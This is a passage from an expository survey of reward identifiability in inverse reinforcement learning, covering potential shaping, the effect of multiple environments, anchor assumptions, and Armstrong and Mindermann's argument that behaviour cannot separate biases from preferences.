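In both counts, the number of unknowns minus the number of free dimensions equals the number of facts. Fitting the reward therefore uses every fact and leaves none to test it. Some reward will fit whatever the cat does, provided the cat takes every action at least occasionally.

This changes if the observer records behaviour in fine detail but requires the reward to be coarse. Suppose the reward may depend on the place and the action, but not on how long the cat has been there, and that the cat flap works the same way however long the cat has been there. Then a softmax cat must behave identically in all three copies of the kitchen.

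The soft Bellman equation has only one solution. We can find it for the six states by solving the equation for the original two and giving each copy the value of the state it came from. These values solve the six-state equation because copies of the same state have the same rewards and lead to the same places. The copies therefore have equal values, and the cat chooses each action equally often in all of them. We can't explain a difference in behaviour by giving the copies different values of $v$, because $v$ is free only as long as the reward can change to match it.

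Suppose the cat stays in the kitchen 80% of the time when it has just arrived, 80% after one turn, and 30% after that. No reward on places and actions can produce these figures, so the observer can reject every such reward. But an observer who didn't record how long the cat had been there would only see it stay 63% of the time in the long run, and would find a reward on places and actions that fits this figure perfectly.

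The table gives the counts for different combinations of reward and record. The last column gives the number of independent equations the cat's behaviour must satisfy for at least one reward of that kind to fit.

| Reward depends on | Observer records | Unknown rewards | Facts | Free dimensions | Possible refutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place, action | Place | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Place, duration, action | Place, duration | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
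| Place, action | Place, duration | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Place | Place | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Place | Place, duration | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Even without the durations, the cat's behaviour could rule out a reward that depends only on the place. Staying in the kitchen and coming in from the garden both end in the kitchen, so under such a reward the cat must choose the kitchen equally often from either place. If it chose the kitchen 80% of the time when already there but only 60% of the time when in the garden, no reward that depends only on the place would fit.

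The zeros in the last column illustrate Tversky's charge of emptiness. The theory that the cat maximises some reward can be tested only if the reward must be the same for some outcomes that the observer can tell apart.

The refutation can fail for a perfect agent, because a constant reward makes the agent indifferent, so it may do one thing on arrival and another later. An indifferent softmax agent has no such freedom, because it chooses each of two actions half the time. The refutation also requires the noise level $\lambda$ to be the same in every copy. If the cat became sleepier and more erratic the longer it stayed, its choices could drift towards 50% without any change in what it wanted.

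A difference in behaviour between two copies also doesn't show that the reward differs between them. Suppose the kitchen is more rewarding once the cat has been there for two turns, perhaps because someone then feeds it. After one turn, the cat will already be more reluctant to leave than it was on arrival, because the food is only a turn away. The observer can conclude that the reward depends on how long the cat has stayed, but not at which turn the reward changes.

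Deadlines have the same effect. Cao and colleagues consider an agent that acts for a fixed number of turns under a reward that must stay the same throughout. Each turn in effect has its own copy of the states, and the copies have different dynamics because nothing follows the last turn. The agent may therefore behave differently near the end without contradicting the model. Even so, they note that an arbitrary observed policy may not fit any reward of this kind.

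### Rewards that depend on the next state

So far the reward has depended on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate let it depend on the next state as well, and this adds a further kind of ambiguity that they call $S'$-redistribution. Two rewards differ only in this way if, for every state and action, they have the same average over the next state:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s').$$

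The guest fumbled the apple 10% of the time, so rewards of 1 for getting hold of it and $-1$ for fumbling it made reaching worth 0.8. Reaching would also be worth 0.8 if both outcomes had a reward of 0.8, or if getting the apple had a reward of 0 and fumbling it had a reward of 8. In the last case, the guest reaches for apples hoping to drop them. Her choices are the same in all three cases, as long as the chance of fumbling stays at 10%.

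Skalse and Abate proved that a softmax policy determines a reward of this kind only up to potential shaping and redistribution. The same is true of the Boltzmann-rational policy, although its choice probabilities differ.

For the cat, there are now 8 unknown rewards instead of 4. The policy still supplies only 2 facts, so 6 dimensions are free: 2 from shaping and 4 from redistribution. With each state split into three, there are 72 unknown rewards, 6 facts and 66 free dimensions. Most of the unknown rewards are for transitions that never happen. The cat flap always works, so a cat that chooses to stay in the kitchen never ends up in the garden, and the reward for that transition can be any number. These rewards make no difference until the environment changes.

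Cao and colleagues assumed finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot arm that can take any angle. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives the most general version of the theorem. It drops this assumption for agents that act over a fixed number of steps, and lets both the reward and the potential change from step to step. Adding a function $h$ to the reward leaves the distribution of the agent's trajectories unchanged exactly when $h$ is potential shaping plus a function that is zero along those trajectories with probability 1. For example, an arm with a continuous range of angles might have zero probability of stopping at exactly 30 degrees, so a huge reward for that one angle would not change its behaviour. If the policy must also stay the same in situations the agent never reaches, only potential shaping is left.

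Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show how to find the ambiguity when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The weights can change in some directions without changing the behaviour. These are exactly the directions in which the agent's best achievable value, as a function of the weights, has no curvature, and they are the same whatever the true weights are. If the two features are "in the kitchen" and "in the garden", for example, the only such direction raises both weights equally. A researcher can therefore work out how much ambiguity a set of features leaves before learning anything about the agent's weights.

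### When the ambiguity matters

An observer often doesn't need to know which of the remaining rewards is the true one. To make this precise, Skalse and Abate treat ambiguity as a partition, this time of reward functions rather than histories. Anything calculated from a reward function defines such a partition, with two rewards in the same cell if the calculation gives the same result for both. If the calculation gives the agent's policy, an observer who knows the policy knows which cell the true reward is in, but can't narrow it down further.

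An intended use of the reward also defines a partition, in which two rewards share a cell if they lead to the same result. The data are sufficient for that use if every cell of the data's partition lies inside a single cell of the use's partition. For example, the values of all actions in all states determine the value of every state, so the action values are enough for someone who needs only the state values, but the state values are not enough for someone who needs the action values. More generally, anything calculated from the data leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the data do.

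Skalse and Abate apply this to finding an optimal policy and to ranking all policies from best to worst, both in the environment where the observer watched the agent. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A softmax policy leaves only the first two undetermined, so it provides enough information for both uses. For instance, all three rewards in the cat's table agree that a cat starting in the kitchen does better by staying there for good than by alternating between the two places, and that the difference is 7.3. The observer needs to know $\lambda$ to determine the size of the difference, because otherwise they could not tell a cat with strong preferences and a lot of noise from one with weak preferences and little noise.

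A perfect agent's behaviour reveals less about its rewards than a softmax agent's. If a perfect agent has three options and always takes the first, the rewards could be 3, 2 and 1, or 3, 1 and 2. A softmax agent with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and $\lambda=1$ would choose the options about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, which reveals the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour generally does not determine the ranking of policies unless there is one state and two actions. Some particular rewards are exceptions. For example, if the observer sees that the first two options are equally good and better than the third, the ranking is complete.

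Even finding all the optimal policies requires knowing every optimal action. If an agent always breaks ties the same way, an observer can't identify all of these actions from its behaviour, because an action it never takes could be worse than the one it takes or exactly as good.

Skalse and Abate also measure how far apart the rewards in a cell can be. They construct distances that are small exactly when someone who optimised one reward instead of the other would lose little. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers doesn't have this property, because a reward is far from the same reward multiplied by 100, which ranks policies identically, and a tiny reward is close to its negative, which ranks them in the opposite order. By Skalse and Abate's measure, all the rewards that fit a softmax policy are at distance zero from one another. Those that fit a perfect agent's policy can be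 some way apart, and Skalse and Abate expect the greatest distance to be large in most environments.

These results are reassuring for someone who wants to choose policies in the same environment, but not for someone who wants to know what the agent likes. In the top row of the cat's table, staying in the kitchen brings more reward than leaving it. In the middle row leaving brings much more, and in the bottom row there is no difference. The value of being in the kitchen minus the value of being in the garden also varies, and is 0, 10 and 1.54 in the three rows. The answers to these questions differ within a single cell, so no amount of watching the cat in this house will settle them.

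## What other environments and added assumptions can identify

Watching the cat in a different house might show whether it likes the kitchen, but watching it for longer in the same house won't. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from the free choice of units and zero point and from the constant reward, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental ambiguity arises when the agent never has to make a choice in its environment that would distinguish two candidate rewards. An observer who can change the environment can remove this ambiguity.

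They illustrate this with an agent in a walled grid that always takes a shortest path to square $x$. Only $x$ may be rewarding, or square $y$, which lies on some of those paths, may also have a smaller reward. Moving the walls can show that $y$ is rewarding. Another arrangement shows that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. If the agent stays wherever it ends up and has a discount factor of 0.8, each turn on $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7$, or about 21%, of a turn on $x$.

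An experimenter who could choose any transitions would need few experiments, even with a perfect agent. Amin and Singh's procedure pairs off the squares and lets the agent stay on its square or switch to the other one in the pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best square, and a similar search finds the worst. For each remaining square, the agent then chooses whether to stay there or take a gamble between the best and worst squares. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives the square's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 squares, about 21 experiments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

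In a real maze, a step from one corner can't land in the opposite corner, so Amin and Singh also simulated experimenters who could only build walls. One square in a ten-by-ten grid had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had 0. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

### Two houses or two discount factors

Now return to the softmax cat with $\lambda=1$, and put it in a second house where the cat flap is locked. "Leaving" there means pushing at the flap and getting nowhere. Both actions keep the cat where it is, so they lead to the same future, and only the immediate rewards affect its choice:

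$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{stay}\mid s)}{\pi(\text{leave}\mid s)}=R(s,\text{stay})-R(s,\text{leave}).$$

In the first house, the same expression for the kitchen also includes $0.9$ times the difference in value between the kitchen and the garden. Subtracting one expression from the other gives that difference, which the observer was missing. The table shows how often a cat in the kitchen would choose to stay under each of the three rewards that fitted its behaviour in the first house.

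| Value of kitchen minus garden in the first house | Open flap, $\gamma=0.9$ | Locked flap, $\gamma=0.9$ | Open flap, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log-policy reward) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 (leaving the kitchen is rewarding) | 80% | 0.05% | 7% |
| 1.54 (being in the kitchen is rewarding) | 80% | 50% | 68% |

The last column shows that a less patient cat with the same reward would do just as well as a locked flap.

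Cao and colleagues proved the general result. Each environment leaves one free number per state, so the observer has two unknown value functions, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The reward is the same in both environments, which gives one equation for every state and action:

$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)v_1(s')=\lambda\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)v_2(s').$$

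These equations determine the reward up to an added constant if the two environments differ enough that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that counts as potential shaping in both.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that a computer can check. The equations can be written as a matrix with one column for each unknown value, which gives $2n$ columns for $n$ states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank $2n-1$, which leaves only one direction free. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The condition also held for a grid of 100 squares in which the agent's moves were random 20% of the time in one version and 40% in the other.

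Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors in a single environment are enough only if the actions also differ sufficiently in where they lead. The cat example meets this condition because staying and leaving lead to different places.

These results can also be obtained with a single agent. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing it as it adapts to changes in its environment, which happen often in finance. But the agent's reward must stay the same throughout, and the observer must know how the environment works at each stage.

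### Things the agent cannot influence

Some rewards can't be identified however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the weather varies and the cat has no effect on it. If we add 5 to the cat's reward on every rainy turn, its behaviour doesn't change in this house, in a house with a locked flap, or in a wetter climate, because it receives the extra reward whichever action it takes. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. If that part can take $m$ values, at least $m$ numbers remain undetermined.

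Splitting outcomes by something the agent can't influence therefore makes the reward less identifiable, even with unlimited experiments. The observer might still learn that rain makes the cat like the garden less, because the cat can choose between the garden and the kitchen when it rains. But the observer can't learn from the cat's choices whether it prefers rainy or dry days.

Rolland and colleagues' economic example is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. Their model has 400 states, and two environments with different volatility give a matrix of rank 552, but identification requires a rank of 799. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment). This makes the weights fully identifiable, with no undetermined constant. The assumption rules out a reward for high productivity itself.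 If the managers do enjoy high productivity for its own sake, the weights will still be right, because that enjoyment never affects their decisions, but an estimate of the managers' welfare will be wrong.

### Descriptions that name the environment

All the positive results assume that a state and action have the same reward in every environment. In the cat's case, pushing at a locked flap has to count as the same outcome as walking through an open one, which is doubtful. If the reward may depend on the next state, leaving and failing to leave are different outcomes. Houses with different transitions can then no longer eliminate the ambiguity, because potential shaping on states, actions and next states preserves behaviour under every transition law, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

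The remaining constraints disappear if each outcome includes the environment $e$ in which it happened, so that the reward is $R(e,s,a)$. The single-environment theorem then applies to each environment separately, so for any policies $\pi_e$ and any value functions $v_e$, there is a reward that produces them all. The rewards in two environments no longer have to be equal, so no equation connects $v_1$ with $v_2$. The reward in a third environment is also unconstrained, so an observer can't infer anything about a third house from the cat's behaviour in two others.

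If the cat has one reward for both houses, there are 4 unknown rewards, 4 facts and 1 free dimension, which leaves 1 possible refutation. Locking the flap must change the log odds of choosing the kitchen action (staying in the kitchen, or trying to leave the garden) by the same amount in both places, or no reward on places and actions fits. With a separate reward for each house, there are 8 unknowns, 4 facts, 4 free dimensions and no possible refutations. If the two changes differ, an observer can always explain the difference by saying that the cat cares which house it is in.

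The value of an outcome sometimes depends on its setting. People are happy to shout at a football match but not in a library, and Sen's guest cared about how many apples were in the basket. Amin and Singh mention a psychologist who rearranges a mouse's maze to find out what motivates it. But a food pellet may be worth less to a mouse that is frightened in an open space, and treating the pellet as the same outcome everywhere would then give the wrong reward.

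It helps to describe the environment by the feature that matters instead of by name. Suppose the observer has watched the cat in four houses, two with a dog and two without. If the reward may depend on whether there is a dog, but on nothing else about the house, the observer can still compare the two houses in each pair. If those houses differ enough, the reward is identifiable up to one constant for houses with dogs and another for houses without. The two constants remain unknown because the cat never chooses whether to live with a dog. Dreier faced the same difficulty with Maurice, who could never choose between the two ways of staying at home.

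So the observer has to decide which differences between environments may matter to the agent before the comparison can show anything. Evidence can count against a particular choice, as when the cat's behaviour changes by different amounts in the kitchen and the garden. But it can't show that the agent cares about an allowed difference, since the extra rewards could be compensating for a mistake in the model of how the cat decides.

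### Known rewards for one action

Many researchers have data from only one environment, so they restrict the reward instead. Economists often assume they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state, such as 0 for doing nothing. This adds one equation per state, which is exactly enough to determine the free numbers $v(s)$. Rawat and Rust explain that the observer can then work out the values of all other actions from how often the agent chooses them.

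The assumption rules out any refinement that would leave the anchor action's reward unknown in some circumstances. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Suppose the cat really gets 1.54 for each turn that begins in the kitchen and 0 for each that begins in the garden, but the observer assumes that staying put is worth 0 in both places. The estimated reward is then about $-13.9$ for leaving the kitchen and $+13.9$ for leaving the garden. These estimates imply that a cat locked in the garden would push at the flap almost every turn, when it would really do so half the time.

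An anchor is more plausible if the anchored action ends the process. In a 2026 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee, Sudhir and Wang modelled readers of serial fiction, who continue or stop after each episode. Lee and colleagues assume that stopping has reward 0 and that nothing of value follows it. The documentation of the software package econirl calls these assumptions a "two-constraint normalization".

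If a reader continues 90% of the time after every episode and $\lambda=1$, continuing must be worth $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.20$ more than stopping, and having the choice is worth $-\log 0.1\approx 2.30$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for reading one episode is therefore $2.20-0.9\times 2.30\approx 0.12$. Nearly all the value of continuing comes from being able to read further episodes.

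But stopping at a cliffhanger may be worse than stopping at the end of a chapter that resolves the plot. If the true reward for stopping at the cliffhanger is $-1$ and the model assumes 0, the estimated reward for reading on from there is too high by 1, and the estimated reward for the episode that led up to it is too low by 0.9. The model then counts relief from suspense as enjoyment of the next episode. This error can't be detected from the choices, because it is a case of potential shaping.

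### Rewards on states only

Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Under this assumption, Cao and colleagues give the necessary and sufficient condition for one environment to identify a softmax agent's reward up to a constant. When transitions are deterministic, the condition is that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. For example, the kitchen and the garden are linked because a cat in the kitchen can stay there or go out.

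The condition fails if states alternate between day and night. No state leads to both a day state and a night state, so no link connects the two groups. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 1 from every night-time reward would not change behaviour.

If rewards depend only on states, outcomes can't be refined by action, so an agent can't enjoy doing something apart from where it leads. Suppose the cat has the log-policy reward, which depends on what it does in each place. An observer who allows only rewards on states will conclude that it gets 1.54 for being in the kitchen. This fits the cat's behaviour in the first house exactly, but the observer will then predict that a cat behind a locked flap in the kitchen stays still half the time, when it will do so 80% of the time.

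Justin Fu and colleagues used this restriction in 2018 to learn rewards that would still work after the environment changed. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains one network to behave like the expert and another to distinguish the first network's behaviour from the expert's. The second network's score is a reward plus a shaping term, which can absorb the part of the score that depends on the old environment. They proved that the method recovers the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues later pointed out that the original conditions were imprecise about which actions the agent needed, and supplied the missing detail.

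The best-known test used a simulated four-legged "ant". As Rawat and Rust report, Fu and colleagues disabled two of its legs after training. An ant trained by an earlier imitation method failed completely, while one retrained on the reward learned by the new method learned to crawl. Losing two legs changes what each action does but need not change which positions and movements are good, so a reward on states should still work. For fiction readers, by contrast, the cost of reading an episode depends on the decision to read it, so Lee and colleagues extended the method to rewards on actions and used the option to stop as an anchor.

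### Rewards that seldom change

If the reward can change at every time step, each step adds its own unknowns, and some sequence of rewards can explain any behaviour over a fixed period. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the explanation with the fewest reward changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the period and finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, then repeats this for the time before it until it reaches the start. They prove that no other explanation has fewer changes.

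With this kind of sparsity, outcomes can be split by date only at a few moments. That suits a delivery robot that receives a new task at noon better than a person who slowly loses interest in a hobby. If the reward changes gradually, the algorithm may have to report a new one at nearly every step, which brings back most of the ambiguity. The algorithm can also miss a real change, because if a person's reward changed twice but a single change would have produced the same behaviour, it will report only one. Even if the dates are right, more than one reward may fit each stretch of behaviour.

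### A limited memory

A reward machine lets the reward depend on the past, but only through a small number of nodes. To infer one, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) compares what an agent does in the same place after different histories. If the agent's action probabilities differ, the two histories must have led to different nodes. A computer search then finds all the machines that send every such pair of histories to different nodes.

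The observer must know in advance a maximum number of nodes, $u$. Histories of length $|S|u^2$ are then enough, where $|S|$ is the number of states. If the true machine and a candidate run side by side, their nodes and the agent's state can form at most $|S|u^2$ combinations. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the steps between the repeats doesn't change where either machine ends up. Any disagreement that appears in a long history therefore also appears in a short one.

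For a grid of 16 squares and at most four nodes, histories of 256 steps are guaranteed to be enough, but far shorter ones were enough in the experiments. When a simulated robot patrolled four rooms in order, histories of up to nine steps were enough to recover the machine and the layout of the rooms, apart from their names. This still involved more than 414 million pairs of histories that had to lead to different nodes. A second version of the method, which queries only pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree, needed about 292,000 pairs, with histories of up to 13 steps.

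The limit on nodes rules out refinements that need a longer memory. For example, an agent at the junction might alternate for 50 visits and then always turn left. A machine with two nodes fits the first 50 visits perfectly, so an observer who had seen only those visits could not tell that the limit was too low. If the histories are sufficiently varied, the observer may discover that the limit is wrong because no machine within it fits.

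An observer who knows the machine still can't determine the rewards on it from a softmax agent's behaviour alone. Each combination of a place and a node acts as a state, and the behaviour leaves one free number per state unless the observer adds another of these assumptions.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An observer who can't identify the reward may still be able to predict how the agent would respond to a change. Suppose someone offers the cat in the first house a treat worth 1 for every turn that ends in the garden. Its chance of choosing the kitchen falls from 80% to 60% under all three rewards in the table, because they differ only by potential shaping and adding the treat to each doesn't change those differences. The three rewards also give the same prediction for any other known addition, provided that the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

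Scaling rewards proportionally can distinguish between the reward functions. If all the rewards for actions in the kitchen double, a cat in the kitchen will stay 94% of the time if it likes being there, 91% under the log-policy reward, and only 5% if it finds leaving rewarding. Changes to the transitions can matter just as much, as the locked flap showed.

Lee and colleagues used their estimates to compare ways of charging for fiction. They found that giving away the weaker episodes keeps people reading, and that a platform earns more by charging for the most engaging ones. A price lowers the reward for reading by a fixed amount, so predictions about prices should hold even if the anchor is wrong, provided the model has readers' sensitivity to price right. They also studied rules that let readers wait for free access. These rules change when the next episode becomes available, so predictions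 about them depend more on the anchor.

Rawat and Rust quote a similar conclusion from the economists Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who urge caution but see "room for optimism" because important classes of predictions are robust. Rolland and colleagues found an exact test for changes in the transitions or the discount factor. Every reward that fits the observed environments predicts the right policy in a new one if and only if watching the agent there would not have narrowed down the reward further.

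They tried this in a grid where wind pushes the agent an extra step in one of four directions. The agent can't influence the wind, so the reward was never identifiable. But after four environments with different winds, further ones added nothing, and a reward visibly different from the true one still gave the right policy under a new wind. The test also succeeded for the firm, whose investment at a volatility of 0.6 could be predicted from observing it at 0.02 and 0.04.

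Predictions become much harder if the reward depends on the next state, because of the redistribution that Skalse and Abate describe. The guest's behaviour with dry apples showed only that reaching was worth 0.8 on average. She fumbles wet apples half the time, so reaching for one is worth 0 under the original rewards of 1 for getting the apple and $-1$ for fumbling it. But it is worth 100 under rewards of $-24$ for getting the apple and 224 for fumbling it, which fit her earlier behaviour equally well. The same construction can produce any other number. If the next-state probabilities change for every action, the old behaviour does not constrain the new behaviour at all.

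Watching her reach for wet apples as well would help identify her rewards. If reaching is worth 0.8 with dry apples and 0 with wet ones, the only rewards that fit are 1 for getting the apple and $-1$ for fumbling it. This assumes that a wet apple is as good as a dry one. If she minds the wetness, getting a wet apple is a different outcome from getting a dry one, and the two averages no longer determine the rewards.

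## Telling mistakes from unusual preferences

Nora pays $70 a month for a gym and never goes. If the only outcomes are money and health, she is making a mistake. If outcomes can be described more finely, she may simply prefer staying at home as a member to staying at home having given up. Every payment she makes fits both explanations, but whether we should help her change or leave her alone depends on which is right.

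Real gym members behave like milder versions of Nora. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), studied the records of 7,752 members of three clubs in New England. Those who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went about 4.3 times a month, so they paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. They lost about $600 each over a membership. On average, members let more than two months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract.

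Several explanations fit the high cost per visit. Some rely on a finer description of the outcomes, since members may dislike paying each time they go or may value other benefits of membership. Others involve error, such as overestimating one's future self-control. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence, partly because users predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.17. A dislike of paying per visit doesn't explain that gap. But this evidence relies on what people said about their future visits, not on their choice of contract.

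### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann put both kinds of explanation into one framework. They represent all of a person's rationality and biases by a planner $p$, which is a function from reward functions to policies. A pair $(p,R)$ of a planner and a reward function is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. As before, the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, which is deterministic.

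Suppose a gym visit takes effort worth $20 on the day and brings health worth $30 later. Nora's planner has present bias, which halves the weight of everything after today. When she decides whether to stay a member next month, the effort, the health and the fee all lie in the future. Nine visits would bring a net benefit of $90, more than the fee, so she keeps the membership. On the day of a visit, the effort counts in full but the health counts for only $15, so she stays at home. She doesn't foresee this, and next month she keeps the membership again.

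The table shows this pair and six others that produce the same behaviour. The first four rows give monthly totals in dollars. In the second row, membership itself is worth $80 to her and visits bring no benefit.

| Planner | Pay and go | Pay and stay at home | Cancel | Best for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 20 | −70 | 0 | Going |
| Picks the best option | −170 | 10 | 0 | What she does now |
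| Picks the worst option | 20 | −70 | 0 | Going |
| Picks the best option | −20 | 70 | 0 | What she does now |
| Ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | What she does now |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | Anything else |

There are infinitely many such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. Knowing Nora's policy therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that can produce her policy from some reward is compatible with it.

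Watching her in other environments need not help. A locked cat flap was informative about the cat because the observer knew how the cat turned rewards into actions. If the planner is unknown, it may have different biases in each environment, and new behaviour can always be put down to a new bias. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing a policy given a reward is

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

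which has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

### How badly a helper could do

Someone who doesn't know Nora's reward might still hope to find a safe way of helping her. The regret of a policy is the value of the best policy under her true reward minus the value of the policy the helper chose. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that observe a corrupted reward. For any policy $\pi$,

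$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

To see why, let $\pi'$ and $R$ be the policy and reward with the largest regret, $M$. Under $R$, the best policy scores $M$ higher than $\pi'$, and under $-R$ the same policy scores $M$ lower than $\pi'$. Whatever policy the helper chooses, its shortfall from that best policy under $R$ and its shortfall from $\pi'$ under $-R$ add up to exactly $M$. At least one of the two shortfalls is therefore $M/2$ or more, and if every reward is possible, the true reward could be the one that produces that shortfall.

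Suppose the helper must either keep or cancel Nora's membership, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Either choice could have a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and the bound shows that no method of choosing can guarantee less.

A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS 2018 submission objected that this result was not new. Everitt and colleagues had already shown that an agent can do badly if it assumes nothing about how its reward was corrupted, and an unknown planner plays the same role as an unknown corruption. The reviewer still held this view after reading the authors' reply, and advised them to emphasize their results about simplicity more.

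### Three degenerate pairs

The last three rows of the table are examples of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which one can construct from any policy:

- an indifferent planner, which returns $\pi$ whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the indicator reward $R_\pi$;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with $-R_\pi$.

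On the first account, Nora wants nothing and acts by rote. On the second, she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds. On the third, she wants to do anything other than what she does and always fails.

The first pair puts the information that determines the behaviour into the planner and leaves the reward empty. The second pair puts that information into the fully refined reward, from which even a planner that never looks ahead can produce any deterministic behaviour. So limiting either the planner or how finely outcomes may be described doesn't help if the other is unrestricted.

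### Does simplicity rule out contrived outcomes?

A reward for paying the gym and staying at home seems contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, won't eliminate it. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

Take any compatible pair $(p,R)$, including the sensible one. Running $p$ on $R$ produces the policy, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with a short addition, and

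$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1 .$$

In the other direction, a program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair with another short addition. For the indicator reward, the addition is "return 1 if the action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 otherwise". Therefore

$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(\pi)+c_2\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2 .$$

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

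A program can generate the indicator reward from the policy, so the reward is simpler than it looks when written out as a table with an entry for every history. More data doesn't change this. Suppose Nora also buys language courses she never starts and vegetables that rot in the fridge. A single present bias would explain all these purchases more briefly than a separate taste for each kind of waste. But the shortest program for her policy can use that regularity too, and the indicator reward only has to call that program.

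If a pair $(p,R)$ fits, $(-p,-R)$ also fits, where $-p$ treats every reward as if its sign were reversed. The two minus signs cancel, as in the third and fourth rows of the table. They add little code, so simplicity hardly helps to distinguish what Nora wants from the exact opposite.

A small difference in complexity can make a large difference in probability. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve the prior for every extra bit of program. A difference of 20 bits is tiny compared with the length of a program for a human being, but it changes the odds by a factor of about a million. The inequalities therefore allow the sensible pair to be the simplest and by far the most probable. To show that Occam's razor favours the wrong pairs, one has to show that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the policy.

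### Is the sensible pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann state this claim as a conjecture and give three arguments for it. First, a sensible pair contains a lot of numerical detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to quantify each such effect.

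This argument is weaker than it seems because the policy is complex too. It already specifies what the person would pay for chocolate and for wine after seeing any number. The relevant measure is how much complexity the sensible pair adds to the policy.

The second argument is that people disagree about which behaviour is rational, so choosing one decomposition of a policy requires information that is not in the policy. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in 1974 that people differed over the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds when they heard arguments for one side.

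Extra information doesn't always require a much longer program, however. The shortest program for Nora's behaviour might already weigh health against effort and halve the value of whatever comes later. It would then contain the sensible pair, and the observer would only have to label which parts belong to the planner and which to the reward. But the program's length doesn't settle which labels are right, because the program is the same either way. If the halving belongs to the planner, Nora is biased and would be better off going to the gym. If it belongs to the reward, she cares more about today than about next week, and staying at home on the day is no mistake.

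The third argument is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple method of separating preferences from errors and have not found one. This is some evidence that no short method exists, though many problems with short solutions also went unsolved for a long time.

Armstrong and Mindermann's draft assumed that the sensible pair contains more information than the policy by at least five times a certain constant. One reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, since the constant could be large, but found the explanation in their reply convincing. Another complained that the paper was about human irrationality but contained no human data.

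### Other measures of simplicity

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair of planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, finding a maximum and applying a planner to a reward, have short programs. Ordinary languages meet this condition, but Armstrong and Mindermann admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. A language with human psychology built in might well make the sensible pair short, but its designer would already have decided what counts as a bias.

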